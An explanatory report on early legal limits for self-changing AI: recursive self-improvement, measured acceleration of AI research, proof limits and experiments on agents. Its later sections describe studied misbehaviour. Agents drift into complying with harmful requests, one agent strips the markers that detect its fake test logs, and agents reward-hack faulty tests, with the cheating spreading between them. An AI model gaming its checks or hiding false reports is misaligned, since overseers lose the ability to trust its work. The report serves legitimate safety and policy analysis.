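# Early legal limits on AI systems that change themselves

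## What it means for an AI system to change itself, and when the law can step in

A self-changing AI system is one whose behaviour changes after its developer has tested or released it. The system may learn, edit its own memory, tools or code, or help build the model that replaces it. Such systems range from decades-old kinds of email filter to the software agents that now write most of the code at some of the largest AI companies. They are hard to regulate because product safety rules usually rely on testing, and a test result describes a system only as it was when tested. Legislators have to decide whether to limit such systems before they cause harm, or leave developers free to build them and let the courts deal with any damage.

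An ex ante limit is a legal rule that binds before any harm occurs, such as a ban, a licence, a required test or a cap. For example, the state forbids people to drive without a licence even if they have never hurt anyone. Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay or change conduct that a court imposes after harm has occurred. If a driver runs into a neighbour's fence, the neighbour can sue for the cost of the fence. The two often apply together, so having a licence does not excuse the driver from paying for the fence.

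The two main forms of liability are negligence, which covers harm people cause by failing to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which applies whether or not they took care. The difference matters for software that changes, because a developer may take all reasonable care before release and the software may still cause harm a year later. The victim might then recover nothing under negligence.

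A court can also wait for the facts of a case, but a legislature that acts in advance has to define what it is limiting. The term "self-changing" covers processes that have little in common technically.

### Learning, editing and building successors

Continual learning means updating a model from new data while it is in use. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, of which a large model has billions. Developers usually freeze the weights once training ends, so everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot uses the same weights. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing. Inspectors can't read weights like a document, so they have to test the model again to find out what the new ones do.

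An AI agent can also change while its weights stay frozen. An agent is a model that works in a loop with software tools. It opens files, runs programs and reads the results before it picks the next step. It can also rewrite material such as saved notes, standing instructions or small programs it has made for its own use. The model reads that material at the start of the next job and behaves differently as a result. An inspector can at least open these files and compare them with earlier versions.

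A model can help build its successor without changing itself. It writes training code, prepares data or runs experiments, and this work helps create a separate model with its own weights. In the extreme form of this process, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. Each new model gives regulators an obvious point for review, though a company may use the model for its own research well before the public sees it.

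Self-change is distinct from autonomy, which is how much a system does without a person directing or approving its steps. An agent with frozen weights and no saved notes can work alone all night without changing. A bank's fraud detector might learn from every day's payments even though an employee checks each update before it takes effect. A statute about autonomy would cover the agent but not the fraud detector, and a statute about self-change would do the reverse.

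Each time a user marks a message as spam, a spam filter can adjust its estimate of how strongly certain words or senders indicate junk. This is continual learning, so the filter is a self-changing system under these definitions. A legislature that required a licence for every such system would have to license spam filters. If the vendor's engineers instead wrote a new version every month and sent it to customers, the filter would not count as self-changing, even though it might change just as much.

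Suppose a coding agent saves notes after each job. One note might record which command runs a project's tests, and another that a particular security check tends to fail and that skipping it saves time. The second note makes the agent more dangerous, even though its weights are identical to those the developer tested. Deleting the note undoes the damage, but someone has to think to look for it. Approving each command the agent runs is separate from checking its notes, and a careful supervisor might catch the skipped check without ever learning that a note caused it.

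The hardest case is a laboratory whose model writes most of the code that trains the next model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already comes close. According to its paper *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This case meets the definition of a self-changing system because Claude helps build its successor. It is not recursive self-improvement (RSI), because people still choose what to build and which results to believe. Anthropic reports that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to use judgement in choosing goals.

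### From the ultraintelligent machine to recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) predates the companies now pursuing it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a critical essay for the website Tech Policy Press, begins with Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term RSI, later proposed that the process could start with a "seed AI", a first system able to produce an improved version of itself, which could then do the same.

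The first half of Good's argument is nearly true by definition, because a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task also outperforms them at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to speed up research by more than the next improvement grows harder to find. If ideas run out faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows down. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which will happen. Good also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone, whereas the AI systems that first helped with AI research were far weaker than the people they helped.

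That early help is one reason people disagree about whether RSI has begun. The Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some leading companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. RSI has therefore long been under way by the broad definition, but has not happened by the narrow one. Anthropic, which defines RSI as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", says "we are not there yet". Legislators have started to draft bills on RSI, and if one became law, a court could not apply it without knowing which definition to use.

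The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, runs an initiative on overseeing recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from that initiative, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question is useful to regulators because they can find out how a company has arranged its models, staff and permissions. Inspecting a company for "self-improvement" in the abstract is much harder.

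*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. An inspector can check who does each of these four tasks. If a model drafts a change and an engineer decides whether to adopt it, the laboratory is still doing AI-assisted development. The definition is harder to apply when an engineer approves hundreds of changes a day but reads few of them, because that person is only formally involved. Human reviewers are already under pressure. Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude began producing so much code, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

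Beyond the wording of the definition, Salvaggio questions what the "self" in self-improvement is. An improvement loop needs something that signals what counts as better and something that changes in response. In coding and mathematics, a program can supply the signal by checking answers, and developers have trained recent models heavily on such tasks. Salvaggio argues that a model cannot currently produce signals of the same quality for every layer of its own construction. Many copies of one model grading one another would amplify their own output, like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker.

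He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 as evidence. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked models to investigate them without seeing the papers. The human researchers then graded the results. The models could build the engineering for an experiment, but they did badly at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at abandoning an approach that had plainly failed.

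Anthropic's own trials partly support Salvaggio. In one, the company had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the signal came from outside, as Salvaggio would expect, because people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

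A second trial tested judgement directly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone on a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This may be an early sign of research taste, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the human went wrong. On 127 other moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

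The objection is a good one against the idea of a sealed loop that runs by itself. It has less force against the possibility that matters sooner, which is a company that improves its models much faster because AI does most of the labour. In that case, the whole arrangement of staff, models, code and computers improves, and no one needs to identify a self in it. Legislators still have to specify which part of the arrangement a rule applies to.

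### How far AI research is automated in late 2026

The most detailed outside evidence on that possibility is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for about eleven weeks, until October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used for training), headcount and AI use.

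METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The evidence METR was free to publish is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025 that number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

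The estimate was lower, at 1.4, when the data included models from all developers. METR sees two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of this acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. METR also found that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". An acceleration on tasks that a program or another model can grade may not extend to messier work.

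Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and METR as close to the industry it monitors. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the project.

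Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, counters the suspicion of a friendly result by pointing out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The published evidence reasonably supports the claim that progress at Anthropic sped up. The size of the change is much less certain, and the public has to take METR's word for how much of it AI caused.

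Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research changed over the autumn. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that meeting this threshold requires progress to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part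 in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. She considers the report bigger news about AI risk than the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Cotra also explains why a doubling of overall progress implies that researchers are improving methods more than twice as fast. Progress in capabilities comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which contributed c and s respectively to the old growth rate. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, methods must improve k times as fast, where c + ks = 2(c + s). That gives k = 2 + c/s, which is 3 if the two contributions were equal and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.

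Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output varies with the square root of each, then multiplying output by k with fixed computing power requires k² times the labour, or 4 to 9 times for a k of 2 to 3. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, Cotra raises the figure to about 10, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff informally report. The result depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour counted for 70% instead of half, a k of 2.5 would require 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.25.

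The same reasoning explains why the companies' figures on code so far exceed any measured progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output with the company's Mythos Preview model, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In September it announced that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. The Associated Press explains that "leads" here means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

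OpenAI has published less evidence on the pace of progress. Ginns and colleagues cite its statement that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold over five months of 2026, which measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not the value of that work. OpenAI has also announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined work. Epoch AI, an outside group, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It asked language models to estimate how long each accepted contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 held more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

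Google's evidence pointed the other way, at least in October. The Decoder reports that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which human developers then review. The share was 25% in October 2024. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that in AI research "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration", and that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. A laboratory can automate most of its coding and still move at its old pace if it is limited by the computing power for experiments or the choice of which ones to run.

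The report is harder to reconcile with what Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few weeks later. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) recounts an interview that the Financial Times ran on November 29, in which he called RSI a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu seems to have been using RSI in the broad sense, for AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and he said that humans would keep oversight. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. Even so, "a major factor" is hard to reconcile with "no significant acceleration", and a regulator who relied only on one statement would have formed a different view of the laboratory from a regulator who relied only on the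 other.

Better tests might settle such disagreements, but the current ones are becoming less useful as models improve. Benzinga reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August estimate because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered further gains. The benchmarks behind METR's published figure have the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update on publicly available models, likewise finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. A legal limit that takes effect at a set level of ability needs a test that can still detect when a model has reached it.

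## What can be proved about a system that rewrites itself

A mathematical proof could succeed where a saturated test fails, because it covers every case, not only the ones somebody tried. Some researchers argue that no such proof is possible for advanced AI. If they are right, nobody can certify a self-changing system as safe before release, and legislators have a strong reason to restrict such systems early. Their argument relies on a result from the 1930s about ordinary computer programs.

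### Why no program can check every other program

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that determines, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose there were one, a program called H. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

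Rice's theorem extends this to any question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no general method can determine whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. Questions about a program's text, such as how long it is, are still easy to answer.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same reasoning to harm. They imagined a checker that always reports correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. They then described a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input for it, runs T in isolation, and carries out an instruction that harms people if T finishes. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts, so the harm checker could be used to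 determine whether any T halts on its input. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so the harm checker cannot exist.

To extend this reasoning to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no procedure can stop such a program whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. The legal article *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), which argues for ex ante safety regulation, cites the result.

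The proof is sound, but it does not depend on self-change. HaltHarm never edits itself, and the theorem applies equally to programs that stay the same for decades. The theorem is therefore no reason for the law to treat a self-changing system more strictly than a fixed one.

The theorem also concerns only methods that must work for every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points this out, even though the survey holds that powerful AI cannot be contained. The question is often easy to answer for a particular program. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops harms nobody. Assuming that a superintelligence can run any program does not extend the theorem to a particular system, because being able to run a harmful program is different from running one. A programming language may include a command for deleting files, but many programs written in it never delete any.

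Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove properties of restricted classes of programs, a practice called formal verification, and they mention its use in train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence because such a system would use a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world. The point about language is weak, because a particular case can sometimes be proved even when no general method exists. One of their own examples is the busy beaver, the simple abstract machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method for finding busy beavers can exist, and when they wrote, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The point about the world is stronger, because nobody has a complete mathematical description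 of the world to use in a proof.

No general method can tell whether a program will ever do a certain thing, but a regulator can find out whether it does so in its first million steps on a given input by running it that far in isolation. If a permit expired after a fixed amount of running time, the regulator would need to check only that period. But the test requires the inputs that the program will receive later, in the real world.

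The simplest way around the theorem is to refuse permission whenever the check is inconclusive. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the harmful runs and allowing all the others, and the theorem rules out only doing both. A checker can still approve the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, but it will always reject some harmless ones, however much engineers improve it. Drug regulators accept a similar drawback when they keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it works.

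Alfonseca and colleagues conclude more cautiously than their title suggests. They note that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, especially one that keeps learning, but concede that computability theory cannot settle the matter. The mathematics rules out a general guarantee of zero risk, but few laws require one. When courts consider foreseeability, they ask only whether a reasonable person could have expected that kind of harm.

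### Systems that must prove a change before making it

Engineers could also build the rule of refusal into the system. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and another program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, which are statements it treats as true, describing its hardware, its starting code, its surroundings and its utility function. The utility function is a formula that scores outcomes, typically by the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher goes through possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine switches to a rewrite once the searcher finds a proof that switching now scores higher than keeping the current code, with the option of searching for a better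 rewrite.

The machine has to forgo improvements it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss proofs that take too long to find. A cautious legislator might accept that loss. The larger problem is that the proof covers only usefulness, as the utility function defines it. If that function gives no weight to harm, a harmful rewrite can pass with a valid proof. The axioms about the machine's surroundings may also be false.

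Developers of self-editing agents have in practice replaced the proof with a test. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own codebases. Earlier projects favoured the versions that scored best on a programming benchmark, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well it can go on improving itself. An inspector who saw only the score would also struggle to predict later versions.

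Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another difficulty with proof in 2013, which arises when a new version will approve changes of its own. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't yet know what they will be. It needs a general principle that whenever these axioms prove an action safe, the action really is safe.

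Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, blocks this step. If a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that accepted this principle for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as "this poison is safe". The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* calls the resulting inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. An agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor then needs a weaker one again, so each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds that solve only part of the problem.

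The obstacle is most serious when a system alone approves its successors. An outside checker can avoid it by examining every new version, as long as the checker's axioms stay stronger than those of all the versions. This favours a rule that a self-changing system may not alter or replace whatever checks its changes.

### How small risks add up over many changes

Without proofs, developers have to rely on probabilities. Suppose an agent always asks before it deletes files, and each change has a 99% chance of preserving this habit. If the changes are independent, the habit survives n changes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 changes and 37% after 100. For the habit to have a 99% chance of surviving 100 changes, each change would need about a 99.99% chance of preserving it. Over a billion changes, even a one-in-a-billion risk per change lowers the habit's chance of surviving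 to about 37%. This is why some researchers wanted proofs for systems that might rewrite themselves that often.

Testing after each change makes the habit more likely to survive. Suppose the test catches 90% of failures, and the developer restores the previous version whenever it catches one. The risk of undetected damage then falls from 1% to 0.1% per change, and the habit has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 changes. If the test catches only half of the failures, that chance is 61%. Repeating the test adds little if it misses the same kind of failure every time.

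Failures in real changes are often not independent, because they share causes. If each change has a 1% risk of failure and nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance of getting through all 100 changes could be anything from zero to 99%. For example, if half of all agents never fail and the other half fail at 2% per change, the average risk per change is still 1%, but 57% of the agents get through all 100.

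Early damage can also make later damage more likely. A coding agent that has saved a note to skip a security check will let more faults through from then on. If the risk rose from 1% to 3% after the first 50 changes, survival would fall to 13%. Researchers have to measure how far real agents drift to find out which of these figures is realistic.

### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

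Until recently, formal verification took experts years, which made it impractical for most software projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this has changed. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse.

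The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude wrote proofs that 239 compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

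A small program called a proof checker confirms every step, so nobody has to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. An inspector could therefore accept a proof even from a company or AI system they didn't trust at all.

Anthropic's proofs apply to RISC-V, a processor design simpler to model than the much more widely used x86. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe it is the first such proof published.

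A proof about a program is only as good as its specification, which states exactly what must hold, and its model of the computer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing these has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Anthropic's model of the computer leaves out programs that run several threads at once, code that loads while a program is running, and faulty hardware. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a program with a correctness proof in Lean, another proof checker. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors, but the runs exposed two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

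Memory safety suits this method because it depends only on what the program does inside the machine. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use, and any violation occurs at a specific instruction. Harm also depends on people and circumstances. The same message can be a reminder from one sender and a threat from another, so proving it harmless would require a mathematical description of the recipient. A memory-safe program can still empty a customer's bank account if its author wrote it to do that.

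Engineers could plausibly prove that the code that runs a language model never crashes, because it mostly multiplies numbers. But nobody knows how to write a specification of harmless behaviour to check the model's weights against. Continual learning also keeps changing the weights, so a proof about one set would not carry over to the next.

Engineers have a better chance of proving things about the software around the model. They might prove that an agent cannot write to the files that hold its tests, or that it can open network connections only through a monitored gateway. Such a proof would hold however the model's weights changed, as long as the agent could not edit the surrounding code. It would not show that the messages passing through the gateway were harmless, so someone would still have to monitor them.

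## What experiments show about agents that change themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how changes to a self-changing agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to do a job) affected its safety. All four kinds of change led to unintended unsafe behaviour, which they call misevolution.

### Agents that became less safe as they learned

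In a training method called Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results, without anyone selecting the material. Shao and colleagues tested models trained this way on standard sets of harmful requests, and each one behaved less safely than the model it had started from. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing every tenth step, and found that safety declined gradually, even when the invented material contained nothing explicitly harmful.

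Another agent, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising the kinds of task it had failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

The models in these tests were small by current standards. Some were base models, which developers have not yet trained to refuse harmful requests, so they had less safe behavior to lose. The results are therefore weaker evidence about commercial chatbots than about the training method.

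Saved notes can make an agent refuse far fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the large Chinese model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. When they then asked it to write harmful software, it refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes and 54.4% with them. If every round had removed the same proportion, each would have kept about 82% of the refusals left by the one before, far below the 99% per change in the earlier example of an agent that asks before deleting files. The comparison agent had no notes, so the test can't show whether the drop came from these particular strategies or from adding a lot of text about getting coding jobs done.

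An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings even when doing so harms someone. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with past actions and the feedback they received. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, took the action that had scored well but hurt the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so. But the researchers designed the histories to lead models into this mistake, so the 60% does not indicate how often agents would make it at work.

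This can happen suddenly. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds before its safety collapsed at round 60 of 100. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, so the timing can't be generalized, but it shows that a clean record over 50 rounds can be poor evidence of how an agent will behave in the next ten.

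In the tool tests, agents wrote a small program for one job and could reuse it for a second job where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, agents did the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the program had a flaw or because they skipped a check when using it. That figure measures how often agents were careless, not how much worse they became. Agents were also poor at spotting malicious code hidden in popular public projects. The best model refused to adopt such code 7% of the time, or 69% when the researchers told the model to assess safety first.

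The workflow experiment is harder to blame on carelessness, because an inspector who read the new workflow would have found nothing objectionable in it. An automatic optimiser searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts and merged them into one answer. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The merging step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

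Simple fixes helped, but none restored the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the merging step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training for one of the Absolute Zero models raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### A coding agent that edits its own program

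Unlike the optimiser in that experiment, which rearranged an agent from outside, the coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edit their own code. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it scores changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof that they are useful.

The system starts with one agent, made up of a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

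Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two comparison versions did worse. When the original agent made every edit, so that better coding skills never improved the editing, gains soon tapered off. When the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit held back all later versions.

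The improvements also worked with other models. Zhang and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the run. When they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code scored 59.5% and the original code scored 19%. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that allowed only changes that raised test scores would have blocked changes that led to the best agent.

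One feature the agents added was a step that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best attempt. This closely resembles the workflow that made Shao's agents comply with more harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but the benchmarks measured coding, not whether the agents refused harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues found cheating when they applied their system to a safety problem. Coding agents sometimes report using a tool that they never ran, for example by writing a fake log in which all the tests pass. The researchers built a check that used markers in the agent's output to catch such false reports, and set the system to reduce them. One version improved its score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The check could then no longer detect false reports, even if they continued.

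The archive keeps every version's code, so researchers can trace an edit like this one, which might have gone unnoticed in a system that overwrote its old versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Keeping that part unmodifiable would also avoid the logical obstacle to a system that approves its own successors.

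Later designs give agents more to edit. Zhang and colleagues had kept the archive and the method of choosing parents fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a newer system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and reports performance gains in several fields. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while working on a job, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

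The capability gains of 2025 have therefore carried over to more flexible systems, but we cannot tell from higher scores whether the safety losses have too. Shao's figures come from models current in 2025, so it would be a mistake to apply them unchanged to the agents of late 2026.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

More recent evidence on safety comes from agents that edited neither their code nor their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on released models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report the problem if they could not finish. Some cheated by making their code return the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. This is a form of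 reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Agents built on it cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid found that the gap came from a sentence given only to the teams, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed for team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 did.

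When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped only partly, since the record still contained working code for getting past the faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

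Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had approved anything. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

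Cheating persisted more within a conversation than through notes passed to a new agent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes had little effect here, but in Shao's experiments notes alone changed an agent's behaviour considerably. The content of the notes probably matters more than whether an agent keeps them.

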